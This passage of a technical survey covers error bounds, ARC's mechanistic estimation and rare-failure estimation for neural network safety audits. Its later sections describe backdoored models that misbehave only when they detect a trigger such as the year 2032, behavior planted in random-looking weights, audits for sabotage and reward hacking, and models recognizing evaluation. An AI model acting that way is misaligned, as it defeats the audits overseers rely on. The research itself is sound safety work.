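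Weights that look like noise might still be arranged so that errors add up for some inputs. A proof of an error bound for a trained network has to rule out every such arrangement, however unlikely. Finding no pattern in the weights is a good reason to expect small errors, but it doesn't prove that they are small.

For the attention scores, however, the parallel is loose. Multiplying four matrices is enough to certify the true row difference of 1.85, and it takes polynomial time. Gross and colleagues lack a way to certify it in time proportional to the number of weights, and the result about random matrices doesn't rule one out. That result is more relevant to proofs that have to cover a huge number of combinations, such as every pattern of active and inactive neurons in a deep ReLU network. Even there it is only an analogy, since trained weights aren't random and a useful bound doesn't have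 to be the best possible one.

### Later compact proofs

The original network had no feed-forward layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tackled one in a transformer trained on modular addition (a + b modulo 59). As in the networks that McCracken and colleagues studied, the neurons respond to the inputs as waves. The layer's 512 neurons fall into groups that each share one frequency. Within a group, the neurons' phases (the positions of their peaks) are spread roughly evenly around a circle. Adding up a group's outputs is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area would be

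(2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

for frequency k and candidate answer c, which is largest when c is the correct answer.

This explanation leads to an error bound that holds for all inputs and takes time proportional to the number of neurons to compute. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so each rectangle's error depends only on its width and on how far the neuron's phase is from the part of the curve it represents. The bound is the sum of these errors. For the nonlinear part of the layer in the main network, the proven bound on the relative error is between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is between 0.03 and 0.05.

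The bound is at least ten times too high because it adds up the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles overestimate the curve in one place and underestimate it right beside that. Yip and colleagues write that they don't know how to compute this cancellation efficiently. They understand the layer far better than Gross and colleagues understood their noise, but they lose accuracy in the same way. Still, in other networks that fit the explanation well, their method gave a median bound of 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

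Worst-case bounds can also succeed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Their proof has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network. Its symmetry means that a single run is enough to determine how far the right answer leads the others on every input.
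2. Bound the difference between the outputs of the real and the idealized network.
3. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than this difference.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running the network on every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. In those cases, the right answer's lead was larger than the worst-case error, so the proof didn't need to show that errors cancel.

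For about half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks didn't fit the explanation of how they worked. The guarantee averaged 91.7% across the 55 networks in which they found no such mismatch. They also tried to turn an earlier explanation of the same kind of network into a proof. That proof guaranteed nothing for any network, even though all of them had the pattern the earlier explanation described. We therefore can't tell from a useless bound alone whether noise compounds in the proof, the explanation is incomplete or wrong, or the proof makes needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

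*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations that describe a network's causal mechanism, because the bound's tightness measures an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length measures its simplicity. The results above suggest that a tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound is weak evidence against it.

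Writing a new proof by hand for every network is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this for language models with many layers. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one list of features to approximate the activations at many layers at once. The proof applies the worst-case recurrence from the first section to the distance between the real activations and the crosscoder's approximation, with each layer's Lipschitz constant as the growth factor. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bound on a single feed-forward layer is somewhat informative, but the bound on the whole model is vacuous. The vacuous bound was expected, and it doesn't settle whether real errors compound across layers, because a worst-case bound would grow either way.

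The new error at each layer is easier to reduce. Much of it arises because several features affect the same neuron, which makes their joint effect hard to bound. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature contribution to a neuron averages 30% of the total size of all feature contributions to it. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the activations almost as well. This makes each layer's explanation simpler and its error easier to bound, but the proof still multiplies the remaining error by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers.

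## Estimates that assume the errors are independent

A proof has to rule out every way a network's weights could line up to amplify an error, however unlikely. The alternative is to assume that the weights don't line up this way, and to revise the estimate if someone finds that they do. The product rule for unrelated matrices makes this assumption, and its estimate of the error in the attention scores was within about 20% of the true size.

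In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed building a general method on this kind of reasoning. They called its main assumption the *presumption of independence*, which means treating two quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related.

### Presuming independence

Suppose a circuit reads three random bits x, y and z, each of which is 1 half the time. One gate computes x AND y, another computes x AND z, and a third takes the AND of the two results. Each of the first two gates outputs 1 with probability 1/4. If we assumed they were independent, we would calculate that the third outputs 1 with probability 1/16. But they aren't independent, because both read x. The third gate outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8.

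The first estimate was too low by a factor of two, and nothing in the calculation showed the error. A heuristic estimate is a best guess based on the relationships noticed so far, with no margin of error. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), concedes that such estimates can be terrible. ARC claims only that when an estimate fails badly, there is a reason for the failure, and adding that reason to the calculation corrects the estimate.

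ARC contrasts this approach with random sampling. Suppose each whole number up to 2^30 has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average value. We check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04, because it assumes that the other billion numbers resemble the ones we checked. ARC instead presumes that each unchecked number is equally likely to have either value and that the values are unrelated. We then learn nothing about the rest from the 1,000 results, and the expected sum of the unchecked values is 0, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. A 19th-century mathematician could have made this estimate but could not have proved either assumption.

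ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never relies on the assumption that unseen behavior resembles the behavior seen so far, though ARC has no exact definition of the term.

### Passing an estimate through a layer

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues apply this approach to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running it on any of them. Their networks have random weights, no biases and no skip connections.

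Their basic method, covariance propagation, tracks the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair, which measures how far the two neurons vary together. Let μ be the list of means and Σ the table of covariances, with the variances on its diagonal. An estimate passes through a layer in three steps:

1. Multiply by the weight matrix W. The means become Wμ and the covariances become WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
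2. Treat each pre-activation as normally distributed, and calculate its mean and variance after the activation function. For ReLU, there are exact formulas.
3. Multiply the covariance of each pair of different neurons by both neurons' average slopes. For ReLU, a neuron's average slope is the probability that it is active.

If two ReLU neurons have normal pre-activations with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, their outputs each have a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Each neuron is active half the time, so the third step gives an output covariance of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The exact value is 0.0258.

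The third step is slightly off because it keeps only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width, so the later terms are very small. But a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink with width, and using the same shortcut there would give 0.25 instead of 0.34. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of such terms, the estimates stopped improving as the networks got wider.

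The same bookkeeping works for approximation errors. If S(l) is the covariance table of the error entering layer l, and D(l) that of the fresh error, then for small errors

S(l+1) = J(l) S(l) J(l)ᵀ + D(l).

This is the recurrence from the first section with a table in place of the single number v. In the all-plus example, the first layer makes all the error's entries equal. The table records this, so it correctly predicts the growth in the second layer, which a constant gain misses. The formula still assumes that fresh errors are unrelated to inherited ones. It could in principle capture the opposition that Chen and colleagues found in Qwen3-32B, because nearly all of that opposition came from J. In a real network, however, J varies with the input.

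### Higher-order corrections

Pre-activations are only approximately normal, because ReLU turns symmetric inputs into lopsided outputs and the next weight matrix averages away only most of the lopsidedness. *Cumulants* can describe the remaining departure from normality. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and the third-order ones measure skew and three-way relationships between neurons. A normal distribution's cumulants are all zero from the third order up.

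A weight matrix transforms third-order cumulants much as it transforms covariances:

κ′_ijk = the sum over a, b and c of W_ia W_jb W_kc κ_abc.

Wu and colleagues pass the cumulants through the activation function by writing the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials. They then add up the ways the incoming cumulants can combine to relate the outgoing neurons, and drop the terms that are negligible in a wide network.

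If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove this for polynomial activation functions at any fixed depth, and their tests with ReLU agree. For a network with L hidden layers, they conjecture that the error is at most a constant times

(L/n)^K.

Doubling the width then divides the error by 2^K, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 2^K. Tests at width 256 roughly fit this pattern. Higher orders also require more computation. A layer with 1,024 neurons has about a billion third-order cumulants, and the basic method's running time grows as n^(K+1). Storing the cumulants in factored form saves a factor of n from the third order upwards.

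### Competing with random sampling

Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives a squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N, at any depth. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) made this error the benchmark to beat. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that for any computation on random inputs, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. If the weights are trained, the estimator may also need advice about their structure. Wu and colleagues give the intuition that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly.

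The paper proves that its best method is faster than sampling for wide random networks. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the paper's method takes time proportional to n/ε². The result holds for a fixed depth when ε² is at most about 1/n².

In ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants.

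The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that the average output became the probability that a neuron exceeds 3. Their third-order method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the approach to other random problems. It reports that similar methods are competitive with sampling for, among other things, counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

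### What goes wrong in deep networks

The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that its methods break down as depth grows, and invited others to improve them. The first prize round used random ReLU networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd, which ran the contest, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

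*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, collects measurements of what went wrong. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated means. Later layers pass these errors on with a gain of about 1, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. The estimate's errors therefore behave much like the network's approximation errors.

Errors from different layers also tended to point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Correcting the estimate partway through therefore often made the final result worse, much as Guo found for compensated quantization. Much of the error in covariance propagation was a consistent bias, so multiplying the final estimates by 0.992 cut the squared error to about a third. Third-order cumulants improved the accuracy 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold at depth 32, where they were also unstable.

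For the second round, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured error rate holds, this should reduce the error of a third-order method by a factor of about 500. In *Everything we tried* (2026), the contestant 504aldo reports a squared error of 3.9 × 10^−6 for covariance propagation and 4.5 × 10^−8 with third-order cumulants. Also approximating part of the fourth order halved the error. Leaving out the skew introduced by a single earlier layer made the error about four times as large, so the estimator has to carry information forward from the early layers.

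| Width | Hidden layers | L/n | Cumulant methods compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better |
| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times better |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse at the fourth order |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Mostly lost to variations of sampling |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | About 200 times better |

The last figure is 504aldo's comparison of contest scores, which combine accuracy and compute. Together, the results suggest that depth relative to width is what matters. It remains open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when a random network gets deeper without getting wider.

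ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error falls as 1/N, so its sum over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true in several cases but false in general, with a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model. One of the positive results covers the covariance of the output of any chain of linear operators, so for chains of matrices the speedup doesn't depend on the weights being random. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires matching sampling.

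### The no-coincidence conjecture

The claim that every large failure has a reason is hard to test, because a failure with no known reason may have one that nobody has found yet. ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is a precise version of this claim for one kind of random circuit.

The circuit Dunbar and Aaronson describe turns 3n input bits into 3n output bits and is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs. If the outputs are effectively random, each ends in n zeros with probability 1/2^n, so about 2^n inputs should violate the property. For n = 10, that is 1,024 expected violations, and the chance of having none is about 10^−445. A circuit with no violations would be an extraordinary coincidence unless its structure explained their absence.

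The conjecture is that an efficient algorithm can check such explanations. Every circuit with the property must have an explanation that the algorithm accepts and whose length is at most some fixed power of the circuit's size. For 99% of random circuits, the algorithm must accept no explanation. It may therefore accept explanations for up to 1% of random circuits, far more than the share that have the property. This tolerance for error makes an explanation easier to provide than a proof, which can never be wrong.

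Dunbar and Aaronson argue that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure, which makes interpretation feasible. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models.

Under the conjecture, only a surprising outcome needs an explanation. Small errors are not surprising if the presumption of independence predicts them. But the errors in Qwen3-32B were much smaller than in a randomly initialized copy, and the opposition between layers is the kind of structure that would explain the difference.

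Even if the conjecture is true, an explanation could be longer than the network itself, and there may be no practical way to find it. Gross and colleagues doubted only that there are short explanations that people can understand, so both they and the conjecture could be right.

### Random networks with independent outputs

Dunbar and Aaronson want a version of the conjecture for neural networks, which requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly unrelated. They consider wide networks without biases whose weights keep the signal at a constant size. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they prove that the outputs become nearly independent as depth grows exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has zero mean over a standard normal input. Tanh meets this condition, as does ReLU with its mean subtracted, but ordinary ReLU doesn't.

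The proof uses the correlation map C(c) = p₀ + p₁c + p₂c² + ⋯, where p₀ comes from the activation function's mean. If the mean isn't zero, p₀ is positive, so even uncorrelated inputs become correlated in the next layer. If the mean is zero, each layer multiplies a small correlation by about p₁, which is below 1 for any nonlinear function. Small correlations then shrink by about 7% per layer with tanh and 27% with the shifted ReLU.

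By the earlier Hermite argument, these same activation functions have a gain above 1. A network's outputs are nearly independent because it pulls similar inputs apart, including an exact input and a slightly wrong copy of it, so independence between outputs on different inputs is no reason to expect small errors. Cancellation depends on a different assumption, that the errors are unrelated to one another and to the weights they pass through.

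The result also requires very wide networks, because the dependence between outputs generally keeps shrinking with depth only if the width grows exponentially with the number of layers. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore state their conjecture for tanh networks whose depth grows only as the logarithm of their width n. The conjecture concerns the property that none of the 2^n possible inputs, which are lists of +1s and −1s, makes all n outputs negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

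The conjecture as written seems to need a change. Each input makes all the outputs negative with probability 1/2^n, so on average one input does. If the outputs are independent, no input does so in about 37% of networks. An algorithm can't accept an explanation for all of those networks and also reject 99% of all networks. Requiring only the first half of the outputs to be negative would fix this, because about 2^(n/2) inputs should then violate the property.

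### Can the estimates work for trained networks?

The most obvious objection is that trained weights aren't random. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), training can make particular higher-order relationships between neurons much more important, and the current method would drop them.

Wu and colleagues tested this indirectly by training a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. They estimated the difference between the two networks from their weights, rather than measuring it on sample inputs, and trained the smaller network to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates get worse as the weights become less random. The same method could estimate the difference between a network and its rounded copy, though nobody has shown that this works for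 networks of a useful size.

ARC proposes splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part, and presuming independence only for the random part. Gross and colleagues did something similar by hand with their attention matrices, and what remained behaved almost like random noise. For larger networks, ARC hopes to update a description of the structure after every training step. But its researchers don't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to turn structure into useful advice.

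They want to watch the training process because a network's structure may be hard to find in its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network in this way, an estimate based only on its weights could miss the hidden structure. A record of the training might still reveal it.

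### Errors without a warning

Even for random networks, cumulant propagation doesn't indicate how far off its estimate might be. With sampling, the spread of the outputs shows how uncertain their average is. The theorems bound cumulant propagation's average error over many random networks, but the error on an unusual network could still be large.

A partial remedy is to compare successive orders. If adding third-order cumulants changes the answer a lot, the second-order estimate was probably poor. But agreement between the two estimates doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both may omit the same relationship.

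The assumption that errors are independent can also fail in a network with random weights. In the untrained copy of Qwen3-32B, the rounding error grew faster with depth than independent errors would have, which shows that the errors shared a direction.

ARC replies that an estimate should change when someone points out such a relationship. This is reasonable, but it can be used to excuse any failure after the fact. The comparison with sampling makes the program easier to test, because we can check whether an estimator matches sampling for a given amount of compute. The counterexample to the stronger conjecture shows that ARC's claims can fail such tests.

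### A rule for many networks and an explanation of one

The gain χ describes a family of random networks, so it can't show whether a particular network is typical. Much of the theory of wide networks has this limitation because it averages over all possible weights.

Cumulant propagation avoids the problem by using the specific network's weights. In the networks that Wu and colleagues study, each output averages to zero over all possible weights, so a rule for the whole family would always give 0. Their method has to predict how far one network's average output is from 0.

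The rule for covariance propagation takes about 15 lines of pseudocode and is the same for every network, but applying it to one network requires a long calculation that involves every weight. The third-order estimator from the contest uses about 5.6 × 10^11 operations per network, as much as running the network on roughly 16,500 inputs. A person can understand the rule without being able to follow the calculation, but the calculation is needed to tell whether a particular network is an exception.

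## What this means for auditing safety properties

A safety audit checks how a trained model behaves, usually before release. It may aim to show that the model behaves well on average, that it shows some harmful behavior only very rarely, or that it never does on any input. These claims need different evidence, and they differ in whether an auditor can safely treat the unexplained part of the network as random noise.

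### Good behavior on average

A random sample is enough to support a claim about average behavior. If a model answers about 90% of questions correctly, 10,000 random questions measure its accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Auditors can do this without explaining how the network works or assuming anything about its noise, but the result applies only to inputs like those sampled.

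An auditor can usually treat the unexplained part of a network as random safely, because a moderate mistake about the size of the noise hardly changes the average. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the error in the attention scores was about 26% larger than independent errors would produce, yet the networks were right on 99.9% of inputs. An auditor can test the assumption by replacing the unexplained weights with random ones of the same size and measuring the accuracy again. A heuristic estimate or a certificate could also support the claim, but neither is necessary unless sampling takes a lot of compute.

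### A very low rate of harm

Random sampling becomes impractical when harmful outputs are very rare. If N random samples contain no harmful output, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so even a million clean samples can't rule out a rate of one in a million. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a rate of one harmful output per million messages would produce about 2,500 harmful outputs a day.

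An auditor has to extrapolate to support a stronger claim, which makes assumptions about the noise matter much more. Suppose a model causes harm only if the noise in some internal quantity exceeds a margin of five standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this happens about 3 times in 10 million. If the noise's standard deviation is 25% larger than assumed, the margin is only four standard deviations, and the rate is about 110 times as high.

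| Margin in standard deviations | Estimated rate | Rate if the noise is 25% larger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 1.3-fold |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.82% | 6-fold |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10^−7 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | 110-fold |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10^−12 | 1.1 × 10^−8 | 8,400-fold |

An error of 25% is realistic, since the discrepancy in the attention scores is about that large. Structure that barely affected those networks' accuracy could therefore make an estimate of a rare event's probability wrong by a factor of 100.

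Measuring the size of the noise more accurately only partly solves the problem, because the shape of its distribution matters too. A Student-t distribution looks like a normal distribution but has heavier tails, so extreme values are more common. With five degrees of freedom, it produces values more than five standard deviations above the mean about 7 times in 10,000, roughly 2,300 times as often as a normal distribution does.

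A heuristic estimate can support a claim that a rate is low only if it includes the structure that affects the tail. A certificate that the noise never exceeds the margin would be stronger evidence because it would rule out this route to harm.

### No harm on any input

Treating the unexplained part as random can't support a claim about every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible inputs of 20 tokens. If a random one of these causes harm with probability 10^−40, no feasible sample will contain a failure, but about 10^54 harmful inputs exist. Someone can search for these deliberately instead of sampling at random. Bartlett and colleagues proved that even a network with truly random weights can have a harmful input very close to a harmless one.

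Only a certificate can support this claim. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a worst-case ablation, which sets the unexplained part of the network to whatever values would hurt performance most. If the model still passes, the noise can't matter. Such proofs are hard to find for the reasons given earlier, and they need a mathematical definition of the behavior. An auditor can define "outputs the largest number" exactly, but not "gives no dangerous advice".

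Weights can also look random and still carry behavior that someone planted. This is one reason Wu and colleagues expect estimates for adversarially chosen networks to require knowing how the weights were selected.

### Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs

Most research on rare failures concerns rates too low to measure by sampling, in cases where the auditor doesn't demand a proof. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up a test for methods that estimate such rates. The task is to estimate how often a small transformer gives a particular token the highest score when its inputs come from a specified distribution. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running the models on about 4 billion inputs.

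The paper compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a given token. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the token, then gives each one less weight because the search makes it appear more often than it normally would. *Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its activations or scores, and uses that distribution to calculate how often the token would appear. Importance sampling was more accurate. The simplest extrapolation, which fits a normal distribution, barely beat guessing the same probability for every token.

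A better extrapolation splits each activation vector into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 1,000 real activations into a million synthetic ones. This assumes the two parts are independent. The method first rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The paper found that the method's estimates are too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Presuming independence can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed risks.

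Importance sampling had the opposite problem in Wu and Hilton's tests. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. They adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This avoids zeros, but a real audit wouldn't have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with many typical activation vectors, discards those furthest from producing the token, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. If a tenth survive at each of six stages, the estimated probability is 10^−6. The method needs a model of which activations are typical. During tuning, a normal distribution typically had about five times the error of a Student-t distribution. The method's estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations but more scattered, and some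 were far too low because the fitted distribution still had the wrong tails.

Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. Parulekar and Liu's method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while recombination did better when underestimates counted much more. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

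### Rare answers from larger models

Chat models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a single request can have rare harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

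To estimate such rates, they sampled from a version of each model that they had altered to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The rates of harmful answers depend heavily on how the request is worded. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from 5 × 10^−12 to 1.5 × 10^−3. The first figure is too low to check by direct sampling, but the second is high enough to matter in ordinary use. Angell and colleagues also note that another AI model decides which answers count as harmful. That model makes mistakes and could fail to recognize harm caused by a capable misaligned model.

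Liu and colleagues do not change the model. They generate many answers at once, pause at intervals, and sort the unfinished answers into groups. They then copy answers from sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Early on, they group answers by the model's internal activations, which can indicate how an answer will turn out.

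The estimate is provably correct on average, no matter how the groups are formed. If the activations are misleading, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. This is a safer way to use an incomplete understanding of a network than assuming that whatever we don't understand is noise.

However, the best version of the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. For one prompt, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions gave averages within 5% of this figure, while random grouping estimated the probability as zero in 91% of runs. But estimates from single runs still varied by more than the probability itself. The figure of 1.2 in 100,000 is also uncertain, since it comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

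The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. After sampling, Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of toxicity and reused the same samples. Their estimates from internal activations stayed within about 2% of the reference, while two methods that sample from altered distributions gave estimates about 60% too low. Those two methods mainly find the kind of harm they were built to find, so an audit that relies on such a method could miss other kinds.

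Auditors can also extrapolate from a set of test requests to the much larger number a model will receive after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for behaviors that never exceeded a chosen level during testing, and its forecasts were accurate in every setting. The forecasts used a curve designed for extreme values. A log-normal distribution underestimated the extremes only moderately, but this made it severely underestimate how often the behavior would occur, much as in the example with a margin of five standard deviations.

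### Estimates without examples of harm

Importance sampling works only if the search finds at least some examples of the harmful behavior. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't need such examples. In its example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all unusually large. If each feature is large 1% of the time and the features are independent, the probability of a flag is 10^−40, which is far too small to estimate by sampling.

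The estimate depends entirely on the 20 features being independent. If a single cause makes them all large together, the true rate could be as high as 1%. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its risk, which is one reason it wants to track the weights' structure during training.

Estimating one layer at a time can also hide relationships between layers. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that doesn't detect the repetition treats them as unrelated coin flips and predicts that they match half the time. The estimator's errors in the two layers are related, just as a network's approximation errors can be.

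A rough estimate of how often a model would cause a catastrophe may still be enough for a safety audit. The Alignment Research Center argues that a model that sometimes deliberately causes one would do so far more often than a harmless model would by accident. An auditor could then tell the two models apart even if the estimate were wrong by a large factor.

An accurate estimate can still be useless if it is based on the wrong inputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If none of the auditor's inputs suggest that date, the estimated failure rate can be correct for those inputs but far too low for 2032.

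### How laboratories use interpretability in audits

In published audits, interpretability supplements tests of behavior. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for problems such as sabotage and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It also experimented with several interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior", including sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which trace how features influence an output), and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations).

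Interpretability tools can help auditors find and understand suspicious behavior. Behavioral tests run the whole network, including the part these tools leave unexplained, so they require no assumptions about that part. But they only reveal problems that occur during testing. Attribution graphs include the unexplained error at each layer, but only for the prompt being studied.

The tools may also cover only part of a model. Anthropic published a wide-ranging alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. An outside summary of its methods, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. If that is accurate, finding no suspicious features would be little evidence about computations in other layers.

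Safety audits tend to conclude with judgments rather than failure rates. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "very low alignment risk", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Readers can't convert that into a probability of harm or a guarantee, though it may be a fair summary of the evidence.

Some researchers no longer aim for a complete explanation. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that Neel Nanda's team now prefers work it can test on practical safety problems in current models. One influence was Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes that it is being evaluated. To study this, researchers need to understand the relevant representation, not the whole network.

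### Making the unexplained part safer to ignore

Researchers have also proposed ways to deal with the noise directly. One is to accept guarantees that have a small chance of being wrong, such as those from the earlier check with random vectors. Using more vectors quickly reduces that chance. With 40 vectors, the check has a three in a million chance of underestimating the size of the unexplained part by more than a factor of two, and with 80 the chance falls to about one in 100 billion. But the check can cover only parts of a network, because it doesn't work across activation functions.

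Another proposal is to train the network to fit its explanation, which would shrink the unexplained part. Because bounds on several matrices multiply, shrinking each remainder could tighten the overall bound a lot. For the attention scores, halving each of the four remainders would divide the operator-norm bound by 16, from six steps in number size to about 0.4, which is tight enough to be useful.

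Training a large model to match an explanation could greatly reduce its accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues' language model lost almost half its accuracy under a related constraint that forced the worst-case bound to be small. The network might also learn to match the explanation on the training inputs but behave differently on others. A certificate that covers all inputs would detect this, but a comparison on sample inputs might not.

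Adding random noise of a known size to every layer, both during and after training, may also help. Any mechanism that affects the output then has to be strong enough to stand out from the noise, so an auditor could ignore weaker patterns. But the auditor has to consider a pattern's total strength across all neurons. If 10,000 neurons each shift by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, together they form a signal of ten standard deviations.

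Comparing the total strengths gives a real guarantee. Suppose each of L layers adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every activation. Suppose also that, for any input to a layer, the explanation's output differs from the real layer's by a vector of length at most a. If the explained network causes harm with probability p on some input, the real network does so with probability at most

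Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + √L·a/s).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula follows from standard results on how well anyone can distinguish two normal distributions with different means. If p is one in a million, the real rate is at most 1.6 in a million when √L·a/s is 0.1, and at most 87 in a million when √L·a/s is 1.

This bound doesn't multiply the operator norms of successive layers. The effect of the unexplained part grows only with the square root of the depth, however sensitive the later layers are. The bound also holds for each input separately, so it doesn't depend on which test inputs the auditor chooses.

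However, the explanation has to be extremely accurate. In a network with 100 layers of 1,000 activations each, the noise added at each layer has a length of about 32s. Keeping √L·a/s at or below 0.1 requires a to be at most 0.01s, or about 0.03% of the noise's length. Current replacement models have errors far larger than any noise of this kind that a model could plausibly tolerate. Maksimov and colleagues found that small networks can learn to suppress added noise, but it isn't clear how much noise a large language model could tolerate without losing useful abilities.

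### Whether an audit needs a short explanation

An audit of average behavior does not need any explanation. Neither does an audit of rare behavior, if the auditor knows which inputs to expect and can recognize harm. Sampling methods can use internal activations without relying on them to be correct, and developers can keep monitoring a model after its release. If a model handles 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior that occurs once in 100 million messages would appear about 25 times a day.

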